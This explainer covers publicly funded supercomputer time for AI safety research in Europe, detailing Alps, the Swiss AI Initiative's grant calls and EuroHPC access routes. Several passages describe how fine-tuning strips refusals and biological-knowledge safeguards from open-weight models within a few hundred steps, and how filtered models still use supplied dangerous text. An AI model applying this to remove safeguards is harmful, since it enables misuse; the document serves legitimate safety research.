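# Public computing power for AI safety research at European universities: Alps, the Swiss AI Initiative and EuroHPC

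## What do safety researchers use computing power for?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is experimental. Researchers question a model, alter it or build their own, all of which takes computing power. Academics in Europe can apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers, mainly Alps in Switzerland and the machines of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme. How useful that time is depends on the experiment and on how much of the model the researcher can see and change.

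### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It uses a very large set of numbers, often billions, called weights or parameters, to calculate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text. In pretraining, the model then predicts each token in that text from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. At the leading companies, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Pretraining produces a "base model", which *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and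 colleagues, 2025) likens to an extremely powerful auto-complete.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Aydin and colleagues argue that a model acquires the overwhelming majority of its reasoning patterns during pretraining, and that post-training mostly reinforces or suppresses them. If they are right, a model that has learned to refuse a question may still contain the answer.

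The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Supercomputer centres usually grant time on them in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a hundred GPUs running for ten hours use a thousand GPU hours. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* page, which advertises research time on Alps, lists grant sizes in this unit. Some centres count node hours instead. A node is one server, and a GPU node on Alps holds four GPUs, so one node hour there equals four GPU hours. An allocation is a fixed amount of machine time that a centre grants to one project for a set period.

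GPU hours measure time, and a newer chip does more in an hour than an older one. To compare training runs, researchers therefore count the arithmetic. One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A common estimate for a whole pretraining run is

C = 6 × P × D

where C is the total in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to predict a token and four to work out the adjustments. Real runs cost more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured 8.32 in place of 6, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Their model of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, an estimate from the Safety Report that Inside Privacy's *International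 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays. That is some three thousand times as much.

### Four kinds of access

Through a commercial API, researchers pay to send text to a company's model and receive text back. Specialists call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, although its developer may keep the training text and code secret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the two kinds of access to ways of testing a car: an API allows a crash test, while the weights also allow an inspection of every component.

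A fully open model comes with its training code and its training text, or the means to rebuild that text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes such material as "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a system was developed. Finally, some researchers can train a model themselves, and so choose the text it is trained on and when in training it sees that text. For each kind of access, the table gives one question that researchers can answer and one that they can't. A frontier model, in the last row, is one of the most capable models at a given date.

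| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | How often does a company's current product comply with harmful requests? | Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter around it? |
| Open weights | Can a short round of fine-tuning strip out a model's refusals? | Which training text taught the model a behaviour? |
| Fully open model | Did a passage occur in the training text, and at which checkpoint did the behaviour appear? | Would the behaviour have appeared without that text? |
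| Training a model oneself | Does leaving out certain text prevent the behaviour? | Does a company's frontier model behave the same way for the same reason? |

### One example: dangerous biological advice

According to the Safety Report, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about a virus, and a researcher wants to know why it did and what would prevent such answers.

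Through the API, the researcher can ask the question in hundreds of wordings and count the bad answers, which gives a failure rate for the product people actually use. The cause is harder to find, because each answer depends on the model, the company's standing instructions to it, and often filters on both the questions and the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that these guardrails can obscure what the model is capable of, and that limits on the number of queries can leave results statistically weak. If the chatbot refuses every version of the question a week later, the researcher cannot tell whether the company retrained the model or added a filter. The researcher can report the fault, and a firm that builds on the API can add its own filter, but only the company can repair the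 model. Some APIs offer a little more access, such as fine-tuning on the customer's data.

With open weights, a researcher can run a model without the company's filters. The researcher can also fine-tune it on biology text and see how quickly expert answers return. If they return almost at once, the knowledge was still in the model and the safeguards had only trained it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps of such training or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Researchers can also record activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it produces an answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applies this kind of inspection to models fine-tuned to decline both unanswerable questions and unsafe ones. The distinction matters here because a model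 may fail to explain how to alter a virus either because it lacks the information or because it was trained to withhold it.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also try to remove harmful behaviour. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model further so that harmful text no longer triggers the usual internal activity, while harmless text still does. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it suppressed biological knowledge well, but further fine-tuning undid the effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough, so a user could remove the protection accidentally.

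To find out where the knowledge came from, the researcher needs the training text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on a fully open model trained on Alps, notes that open-weight developers do not release this text and often disclose little beyond its length. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that links the output of OLMo, another fully open model, to its full training text within moments. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program splits an answer into tokens, finds the longest run of words from each starting point that also occurs in the training text, and discards matches that lie inside a longer one. For the advice about the virus, this could turn up the laboratory manual or journal article a sentence came from. The researcher could also put the same question to successive checkpoints to find out roughly when the model began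 to answer it.

The search finds only exact wording, so it misses advice that the model has rephrased. A match shows that a sentence was in the training data, but not whether the model would have given the same advice without it. Testing that requires a second model, trained the same way but without the material.

O'Brien and colleagues built such pairs by training one model of 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered text and others of the same design on filtered text, with the same total number of tokens. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a list of about six thousand specialist expressions, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. They tested all the models on questions about biology related to bioweapons, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the unfiltered model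 scored 43 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35 per cent. In a harder format, where the model does not see the options side by side, they scored 36 and 24 per cent, the latter about what guessing would give. The average on general tests fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forbidden subject, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards survived.

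This experiment gives much stronger evidence about cause than a text search can. But when the researchers placed the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it readily, and no defence they tried held up against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The models were also small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiment shows that a developer can keep this kind of knowledge out of a model, but not why the chatbot in the example gave its advice, which the company keeps secret.

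### What the experiments cost

Prompting a model is the cheapest kind of experiment. Researchers who use an API pay for the text they send and receive, and an open-weight model of modest size runs on one or a few GPUs. The cost grows when researchers repeat prompts, which they do because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Safety researchers also use computing power to fine-tune models. Each fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for less than a day on two GPUs, but a careful study needs many such runs because a defence that holds against one attack may fail against another with better settings.

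Inspecting a model's internal activity usually takes still more computing power. Recording activations for a few hundred prompts takes little more than running the prompts, but researchers need much more when they save activations for millions of passages and train additional networks to interpret them.

Repeated small pretraining runs take more computing power because each variation requires training a new model. Researchers usually use them to study training-time interventions, which are changes to the training data, objective or schedule meant to alter how the model later behaves. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), for example, compares different times to start an intervention, which requires training a model for each. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, on at most five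 GPUs each. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtered out medical text and, at regular intervals, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting it. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed about three times as much medical text to restore the knowledge in the smallest model and about twenty times as much in the largest. Training only one size would have missed this trend. Even for the largest model, the attacker needed only about two million tokens, which a determined attacker could easily collect in a field as well documented as medicine.

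A single large pretraining run uses the most computing power. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Such a run gives researchers one realistic model to study, but no matched model to compare it with unless they can do a second run. The matched models of O'Brien and colleagues needed an intermediate amount of computing power, about five days each on a cluster of 128 GPUs.

### Do academics need to train models?

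Researchers disagree about whether universities need the computing power at the top of this range. In a proposal without experiments, Aydin and colleagues argue that developers should build values into a model from the first token of pretraining, and they compare today's post-training to "putting lipstick on a pig". Glarou and Jaggi conclude from their experiments that researchers should study how to build and suppress capabilities together, as part of designing the base model. On this view, a university that cannot pretrain models has to leave the most promising safeguards to companies.

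Others hold that open weights and APIs are enough for most safety work. The Safety Report does not address this question, but several of its findings support their view. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and academics can study both on downloaded models. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so any model a university trains will lag far behind. Pretraining also does not solve every safety problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering the training data works for precise knowledge but fails for tendencies such as toxic language, where earlier studies found that it sometimes made models easier to attack.

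A good deal depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective with size across models spanning two orders of magnitude, which gives some reason for optimism. Their largest models were far below the frontier, however, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the pattern extends to models trained on biological sequences.

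Current practice is a poor guide to what the research needs, because few scientists have had the chance to pretrain models. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62 per cent of the 229 language researchers who answered the question had access to fewer than eight GPUs. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers and found that grants of hardware or supercomputer time correlate with extending models and using open ones, while cloud credits from companies correlate with using closed models through APIs. These are only correlations, and "extending" includes fine-tuning, so the study does not show how many scientists would pretrain models if they could.

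## What is Alps, and who can get time on it through the Swiss AI Initiative?

Alps is Switzerland's national supercomputer. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which belongs to the country's federal institutes of technology, operates it for scientists in many fields. Researchers who want to train or study large AI models can apply for time through the Swiss AI Initiative. The two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, run this programme together.

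### The machine

ETH Zurich inaugurated Alps on 14 September 2024, although part of it was already running that June. According to ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024), Alps has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper (GH200) chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU. At its largest, the training run for Apertus used a little over a third of the chips.

Alps would deliver about 94 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran around the clock. No supercomputer does this, because of repairs and gaps between jobs, but the grants can be measured against this upper limit.

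Alps cost CHF 100 million, about $118 million at the time, and needs CHF 37 million a year to run, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss Alps supercomputer to leverage AI for science*. Public money pays for it. Dividing the annual running costs by 94 million GPU hours gives about 40 centimes per GPU hour. The real cost is higher because the chips are sometimes idle and this figure leaves out the purchase price.

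The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of equations. Alps ranked tenth in November 2026 with 434.9 petaflops, or 434.9 million billion operations a second, as Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reports. It had ranked sixth in June 2024, when CSCS had installed only the first stage. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists it eighth at the same speed as in 2026, so it fell to tenth because other machines overtook it. The current leader, a Chinese machine called LineShine, is five times as fast.

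The ranking is a poor guide to how far Alps is behind the AI industry, because companies put most of their new chips into data centres that rarely appear on it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the two largest AI data centres, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s. H100s are Nvidia GPUs of the same generation as those in Alps, and the two data centres' combined computing power is roughly two hundred times that of Alps.

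### Who shares it

AI researchers share Alps with several other groups. The Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, uses it to run a much more detailed forecasting model that better reflects the country's mountains and valleys. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal research centre for the natural and engineering sciences, also uses it. The Square Kilometre Array Observatory, which is building thousands of radio antennae to map the universe, has signed up too.

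To serve such different users, CSCS uses software to divide Alps into virtual clusters, each with its own settings and tools. On the previous national supercomputer, everyone had to adapt to the same environment. The Swiss AI Initiative's large projects run on a cluster called Clariden.

About 1,000 researchers had signed up for Alps around the time of its inauguration, compared with some 1,800 who had used the previous machine. "We cannot serve a million researchers on this system," CSCS director Thomas Schulthess told SWI swissinfo.ch. A company can get time if it works with a Swiss university and pays the costs. CSCS must also give spin-offs from the federal institutes three years of access, which the spin-offs pay for.

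### The Swiss AI Initiative

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Initiative in December 2023 to build large AI models whose workings anyone could examine. They argued that science should lead the field rather than leave it to a few multinational companies. The Initiative was to use ten million GPU hours on Alps over the following twelve months. A single GPU would need more than 1,100 years to deliver that, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. The total is a little over a tenth of the yearly ceiling.

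CSCS provided these hours. Money came later, when the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities and four federal research institutes together called the ETH Domain, gave the Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the universities and outside funders would also contribute.

The same announcement introduced the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs the Initiative. ETH Zurich and EPFL are equally represented on its supervisory, management and research bodies, and each university's AI centre provides one of the two executive directors. A scientific steering committee appoints the leaders of the research areas and decides on resources and strategy. The two universities have equal votes on the committee, and CSCS attends as an observer.

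Some members of the committee also lead research that it oversees. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, EPFL professors Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi are both on the committee and among the leaders of the work on advanced language models. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small country, where the people who understand large models also build them. For large grants, the Initiative reduces the problem by asking outside experts to review the proposals.

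The Initiative opened its computing time to outside proposals in 2025. It planned to give out 10 to 20 million GPU hours that year and set the same target for 2026. Each year's target is between a tenth and a fifth of what Alps could theoretically deliver in a year. Researchers can apply for a small project or a large one.

### Small projects

A small project gets up to 32,000 GPU hours, enough to run about seven GPUs continuously for the grant's six months. Researchers can apply at any time, and the Initiative reviews proposals every month, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026).

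According to the EPFL AI Center, at least one key member of the team must work at a Swiss academic institution. The team must also intend to produce something that others can use freely, such as a model, a dataset or software. Applicants submit a short proposal on the Initiative's website, setting out their aims, methods, the computing time they need and the impact they expect.

Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative*, a notice from Switzerland's network for promoting its research abroad, invites researchers "across Europe and beyond" to apply. However, a safety researcher in Warsaw can join a project and use Alps, but cannot get a grant unless someone in Switzerland is involved.

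CSCS also runs a small-project scheme, separate from the Initiative and open to every field of science, so a Swiss safety group with a modest experiment can apply to either. The scheme offers up to 8,000 node hours for up to a year, which on the GPU nodes equals the same 32,000 GPU hours. Swissnex's *Small Projects on Switzerland's 'Alps' Supercomputer* describes it as an entry point for people who do not yet have time at the centre. The principal investigator must work at a Swiss academic institution. Postdoctoral researchers can apply themselves, while PhD students need their supervisor to apply for them. CSCS checks whether the project is technically feasible and does not rank it on scientific merit. Each research group can apply once a year.

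### Large projects

The Initiative holds two large calls a year for projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running 57 GPUs for the full year of the grant. Projects between 32,000 and 500,000 hours have no call of their own, but the Initiative accepted smaller requests in its large calls in 2025. The 2026 rules state only that requests "can exceed" 500,000 hours, so a researcher who needs, say, 100,000 hours would do well to ask before applying.

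In the fourth call, which opened on 3 August 2026, the main applicant had to work at a Swiss public university or research institute for the whole year, either as a professor or as a senior researcher with a doctorate and at least two years of research experience. Co-applicants could work at a public institution in any country and needed only a doctorate and the ability to carry out independent research. Charities, start-ups and government bodies could join as partners but, according to the EPFL AI Center, could not request or use computing time.

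That last rule matters for AI safety because some of the research happens at non-profits outside universities. Under the rule, a private non-profit could help design an experiment on Alps, but its university partners would have to run it.

Applicants had to submit a short declaration of intent by 24 August and the full proposal by 14 September, both in English. They had six weeks in all, which is not long for a researcher abroad who still has to find a Swiss lead. In the first call, in 2025, applicants could use the declaration to say they were looking for more researchers to join them.

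Under the guidelines for the first call, applicants had five pages to explain the state of research in their field, their aims, what they would produce and under what licence they would release it. They also had to cover the availability of their data and any ethical questions. Anyone who asked for a large amount of computing time had to show results from smaller tests on Alps, so those who had never used the machine first needed a partner with access or a small grant, which lasts six months.

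Outside experts then judge the quality of the science, the strength of the team, the expected impact and whether the team can finish in a year. Two reviewers from CSCS separately check that the software is ready, that it uses the chips efficiently and that the requested hours are reasonable, so inefficient code can hurt a strong proposal. In the first call, the Initiative warned that successful teams might get fewer hours than they asked for. It also expected them to use two-thirds of their hours in the first six months, which favours teams that have their data and code ready at the start.

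#### What grant holders owe in return

The Initiative gives out computing time to produce open science. In the first call, reviewers judged a project's expected impact partly by the value of the models, data and other material the team would release. The obligation to release results was loose, however, as the call's guidelines provided that the Initiative might ask a team to clarify "how or if" it would make them open source. Teams had to submit a final report and acknowledge the support of CSCS and the Initiative.

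Teams had to follow Swiss law and the relevant EU law. The Initiative could also ask them to document their model and the checks they had made on its training data, in case an authority or a court later raised questions about copyright or personal data.

Openness helps most safety work because other researchers can check the results. It is awkward for a team that deliberately builds a model with a dangerous flaw to study it, because the model could do harm once anyone can download it. Applicants to the first call were asked to discuss ethics, but the guidelines set no separate rule for such cases. The words "how or if" leave room to withhold a model, and a team planning this kind of experiment would be wise to settle in its proposal whether it will release the model.

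### Four calls for large projects

The Initiative held four large calls between early 2025 and late 2026. Each listed AI safety among nine topics of interest, alongside others such as health, robotics and climate modelling, but reserved no hours for it. The terms changed considerably over the four calls, according to the EPFL AI Center's call documents.

| Call | Deadline | Who could lead a project | Money per project, besides computing time |
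|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 March 2025 | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain | Up to CHF 1 million |
| Second | 8 September 2025 | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain | Up to CHF 1 million |
| Third | 31 March 2026 | Permanent or tenure-track staff of the ETH Domain | Up to CHF 200,000, in exceptional cases |
| Fourth | 14 September 2026 | Professors and senior researchers at any Swiss public university or research institute | None listed |

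In the first two calls, a project could receive machine time and up to about CHF 1 million for salaries. About CHF 2 million was available in total. In the first call, only institutions of the ETH Domain could receive this money, and applicants had to add matching funds of 50 per cent. By the third call, in spring 2026, the maximum had fallen to about CHF 200,000, and the EPFL AI Center described the allocation of GPU hours as the core purpose of the Initiative.

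The terms of the fourth call are less certain. The official funding page offers only computing time. The submission website, which gave the same September deadline, still offered up to CHF 200,000 in exceptional cases. But that text appeared under the heading "3rd Call" and gave a different date for the declaration of intent, so it was probably left over from the spring.

Either way, applicants now need to fund salaries from other sources. This is easier for groups that already have paid staff than for a new safety group that would have to hire someone to use the computing hours.

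Applicants can get free help from engineers. For the first call, the Initiative offered 48 months of engineers' working time, equal to four people for a year, and did not ask for matching funds. Teams could request specialists in preparing data, scaling up training or testing models. The second call offered the same amount, shared among all the projects. This support is very useful to safety researchers, who may know what they want to test but have never trained a model on hundreds of GPUs. The funding page for the fourth call does not mention help from engineers, but the submission website does.

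More people became eligible to lead projects as the cash shrank. Through the third call, a project needed a leader from ETH Zurich, EPFL or one of the four federal research institutes. A professor at the University of Zurich, which is cantonal rather than federal, could join a project but not lead one alone. The fourth call removed this restriction and let senior researchers without a professorship apply as leaders. This gives researchers abroad considerably more Swiss partners to choose from.

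Companies could apply in the first call, but from the second call onwards small firms and start-ups could take part only as partners without access to Alps.

The third call gave out 8.5 million GPU hours, according to the EPFL AI Center. That is about 9 per cent of Alps's yearly maximum, and enough for seventeen projects of 500,000 hours each. If the Initiative keeps to its target for 2026, it has at most 11.5 million hours left for the fourth call and the year's small projects together.

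On 23 November 2026, ten weeks after the fourth call's deadline, the Initiative's grants page showed no results for that call. For the first call, the Initiative had planned to announce its decisions within about five weeks. Applicants may already have heard privately, so the decisions may not be late.

### Visiting PhD students

PhD students at foreign universities may also be able to use Alps by visiting EPFL. In early 2026, a job board carried a notice titled *Swiss AI Initiative Visiting PhD Programme 2026 at EPFL, Switzerland*. It described stays of three to six months for research that needs a lot of computing time on Alps, with CHF 2,500 a month towards living costs. Students could not apply directly. An EPFL research leader had to nominate them by 28 February 2026, and they had to complete the visit by December.

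After the stay, a visitor could apply for up to 50,000 GPU hours to continue the work, which is more than a small project gets. For a student planning a safety experiment, these hours could be worth more than the stipend. But the job board is not an official source, and neither the Initiative's grants page nor the EPFL AI Center's call pages mention the programme. Anyone interested could ask a research group at EPFL whether the terms are correct and whether the programme will run again in 2027.

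## What does EuroHPC offer academic researchers?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a body through which the EU and individual countries, called participating states, jointly buy supercomputers and share out time on them. According to Data Center Dynamics' *UK joins European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, EuroHPC began in 2018, has its headquarters in Luxembourg and had 35 member countries by 2024. Applying from abroad is much easier than it is for Alps. A safety researcher in Warsaw needs a Swiss partner for a grant on Alps but can apply to EuroHPC in her own right.

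### The machines

EuroHPC's main machines for AI are JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. JUPITER, the largest, ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list, five places above Alps (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), it has about as much AI computing power as 24,000 H100 GPUs, a little over twice that of Alps.

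JUPITER is an exascale machine, meaning it can carry out at least a billion billion operations a second. LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 are one class below, which EuroHPC calls pre-exascale. EuroHPC has since upgraded Leonardo with LISA, which first entered the TOP500 in November 2026. Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

EuroHPC's machines have different chips. Slides by Stylianou, of the Cypriot branch of a network that helps people use supercomputers, list Nvidia A100s and H100s and AMD MI250Xs on the eight machines that were running in 2024. Together the machines had 43,476 GPUs in 7,869 nodes, and about twice as many nodes without GPUs. The A100s are older and slower than the H100s, and researchers who wrote their code for Nvidia chips may have to adapt it for LUMI, which has AMD GPUs.

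EuroHPC allocates 35 per cent of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50 per cent on its pre-exascale ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that helped pay for the machines distribute the rest under their own rules. For example, IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, runs its own grant competitions. Researchers in a host country may therefore have a second way to get time on the same machine.

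EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI Factories, centres that combine an AI-oriented supercomputer with user support. Another 13 sites, called antennas, link countries without a factory to the network. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the support as free and tailored to start-ups and other small companies. Scientists can also use the factories, but they apply for machine time through EuroHPC's calls.

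### Routes for companies and routes for academics

University groups cannot use EuroHPC JU's Playground, Fast Lane or Large Scale routes. Despite their general names, these belong to a track called AI for Industrial Innovation, which is open only to industry. Playground gives newcomers a small amount of computing time within two working days, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval within four working days, and Large Scale is for companies that need more. Small AI companies pay nothing, while other companies can buy time. A start-up that works on AI safety could probably use this track.

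Academics have five routes. IT4Innovations lists their terms for 2026 as follows.

| Route | What it suits | Deadlines in 2026 | Decision | Length of grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Access | Measuring how well a program runs on a particular machine | First day of each month | Within three weeks | 3 months |
| Development Access | Writing, debugging and tuning code | First day of each month | Within three weeks | 12 months |
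| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Research that relies on AI models | Six, from 27 February to 11 December | Within one month | 6 months |
| Regular Access | Larger projects in any field | 30 March and 4 September | Within four months | 12 months |
| Extreme Scale Access | Projects that need extremely large allocations | 4 May and 19 October | Within six months | 12 months |

Most safety experiments on language models would fit the AI for Science route best. It is the quickest way to get a substantial allocation, but its grants last half as long as those under Regular Access. A group that needs a full year, perhaps because one doctoral student does most of the work, may prefer to wait for Regular Access.

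Extreme Scale Access covers LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*. Applicants must show that they need a very large allocation and can use it. A team that applied by the October 2026 deadline may not hear until April 2027, by which time the open-weight model it meant to study could be out of date.

EuroHPC has another AI programme, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a commercial list of grants, distinguishes it from the access calls, which it describes as serving the broader European AI community. An academic with an ordinary safety experiment would use the access calls.

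### One application from start to finish

Suppose the researcher in Warsaw wants to compare how several small language models behave when trained with or without a certain kind of harmful text. She applies through the AI for Science route.

#### Is she eligible?

To use machines that EuroHPC bought after 2020, applicants must be based in an EU country or in a country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, or Digital Europe, its funding programme for digital technology. An associated country is a non-EU country that takes part in a programme, usually in return for a payment. For older machines, EuroHPC accepts applicants from a longer list of countries, including Armenia, Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. Poland is in the EU, so applicants based there qualify for both groups of machines.

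EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientific users whether or not they have funding from a national or European programme. It is also open to public bodies and to companies that take part in EU-funded research projects. Its stated focus includes "ethical Artificial Intelligence" and large language models, so researchers can describe a safety experiment as safety research.

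According to EuroHPC JU, any European organisation may use EuroHPC's machines for open science, including private academic and research institutions. A non-profit safety organisation could therefore run its own experiments, which the large calls on Alps do not allow.

#### Which machine, and how much time?

Next, she has to choose a machine. For technical details, EuroHPC JU refers applicants on this route to LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, a smaller machine in Luxembourg. JUPITER isn't among them, so anyone who wants to use it should check the call's current list of resources first, and may have to apply for Extreme Scale Access.

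EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may limit the availability of some partitions, which are sections of a supercomputer made up of one kind of node. It advises applicants to choose another partition if this happens, but does not name the crowded ones. Applicants would therefore do well to have a second machine in mind and to test their code on both. They can apply in any month for Development Access, which is meant for this kind of preparation. They can also get free help from EPICURE, a support project whose engineers make code run faster and spread it across more GPUs.

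IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from late 2025, gives the call's lower and upper limits as 20,000 and 90,000 node hours. At four GPUs per node, as on Alps, this is 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours. This range falls in the gap between the Swiss AI Initiative's small and large projects, so EuroHPC may be the better choice for a mid-sized experiment, even for a researcher who could apply in Switzerland.

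The amount also depends on the machine. In the 2024 call that preceded this one, a project could get 35,000 node hours on LUMI's GPU nodes, 50,000 on Leonardo or 32,000 on MareNostrum 5, according to Stylianou. These figures are two years old, so they are only a guide. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a web page by a member of a successful team, describes an award of 60,000 node hours on MeluXina through the AI for Science route, a more recent scheme name. The page values the award at about $300,000 at commercial prices. To use it up in six months, the team would have to keep about 14 nodes busy day and night.

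#### How does EuroHPC decide?

The call is always open, but EuroHPC evaluates proposals in batches after each cut-off date. The last cut-off in 2026 is 11 December at 10:00 CET. The only later date EuroHPC lists is 31 December 2033, which suggests that it plans to keep the call open for years but has not yet set the 2027 cut-offs.

Technical experts and scientific reviewers then assess the proposal's excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its implementation, including whether the work plan is feasible. In the 2024 call, according to EuroHPC JU (2024), each criterion was worth up to five points. A proposal needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total.

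EuroHPC awards computing time to proposals in the order they arrive. Under the 2024 rules, every proposal that passed review received time until the hours set aside for that cut-off ran out, so a decent proposal submitted early could receive time when an excellent one submitted on the last day did not. The current call also follows the order of arrival, so the researcher in Warsaw should submit as soon as her proposal is sound rather than spend the remaining weeks polishing it.

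This competition is very different from the merit-based large calls on Alps. It favours groups that know the system and have a proposal ready, but a newcomer with a solid plan doesn't have to outrank famous laboratories, which may help a young field such as AI safety.

#### What happens after the award?

If she applies for the December date and succeeds, she gets access within a month of the cut-off, by about 11 January 2027, and her six months would end in July. That is enough time for a well-prepared series of training runs, but she would struggle if she still had to collect and clean her data in January.

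The computing time is free. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report. EuroHPC also expects the results of open science to be openly available. As on Alps, a team that builds a deliberately flawed model should settle in advance whether it may withhold the model.

The host centre may add its own conditions. *EuroHPC Projects*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, states that applicants are responsible for checking whether they may use the system they have requested.

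### What can Swiss and British researchers apply for?

Switzerland has much closer ties to EuroHPC than it did a few years ago. On 10 November 2025 it signed an agreement with the EU that associates it with Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, backdated to 1 January 2025, according to *Status update* (2025) from the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI). The update covers several EU programmes but does not mention EuroHPC. *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new “HEARTS” antenna* (2025), from GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in western Switzerland, calls the country a "partner". Neither document describes Switzerland as a EuroHPC participating state.

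This hardly matters for ordinary applications. Under EuroHPC's general rules, association with either EU programme makes a country eligible for the machines bought after 2020, and Switzerland is listed by name as eligible for the older ones. A researcher in Zurich can therefore apply through the AI for Science route as well as for time on Alps, unless a call or host centre sets a stricter rule.

The agreement may also help with salaries, which free machine time does not cover. Since 12 December 2025, Swiss researchers have had full access to Horizon Europe calls in strategic areas, including AI, except for some that the EU reserves for its members and European Economic Area countries.

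Switzerland also hosts one of the 13 antennas, HEARTS (Helvetic AI Resources, Technologies and Services). It works mainly on weather forecasting, environmental modelling and data services for AI, together with AI Factories in Finland, Spain, Sweden and Italy. The European Commission is funding the 13 antennas with about €55 million in total, or a little over €4 million each on average. HEARTS could connect a Swiss group to the European network, but its main work is not closely related to safety research on language models.

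Britain's position is clearer. It became a participating state on 13 May 2024 (UK government, 2024). British researchers can apply for time on EuroHPC's older machines because Britain is on the same list as Switzerland, and on the newer ones under the general rule because Britain is associated with Horizon Europe. Membership also lets them join EuroHPC research projects funded by Horizon Europe. Individual calls may still impose restrictions, as they may for Swiss applicants.

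### The AI Gigafactories

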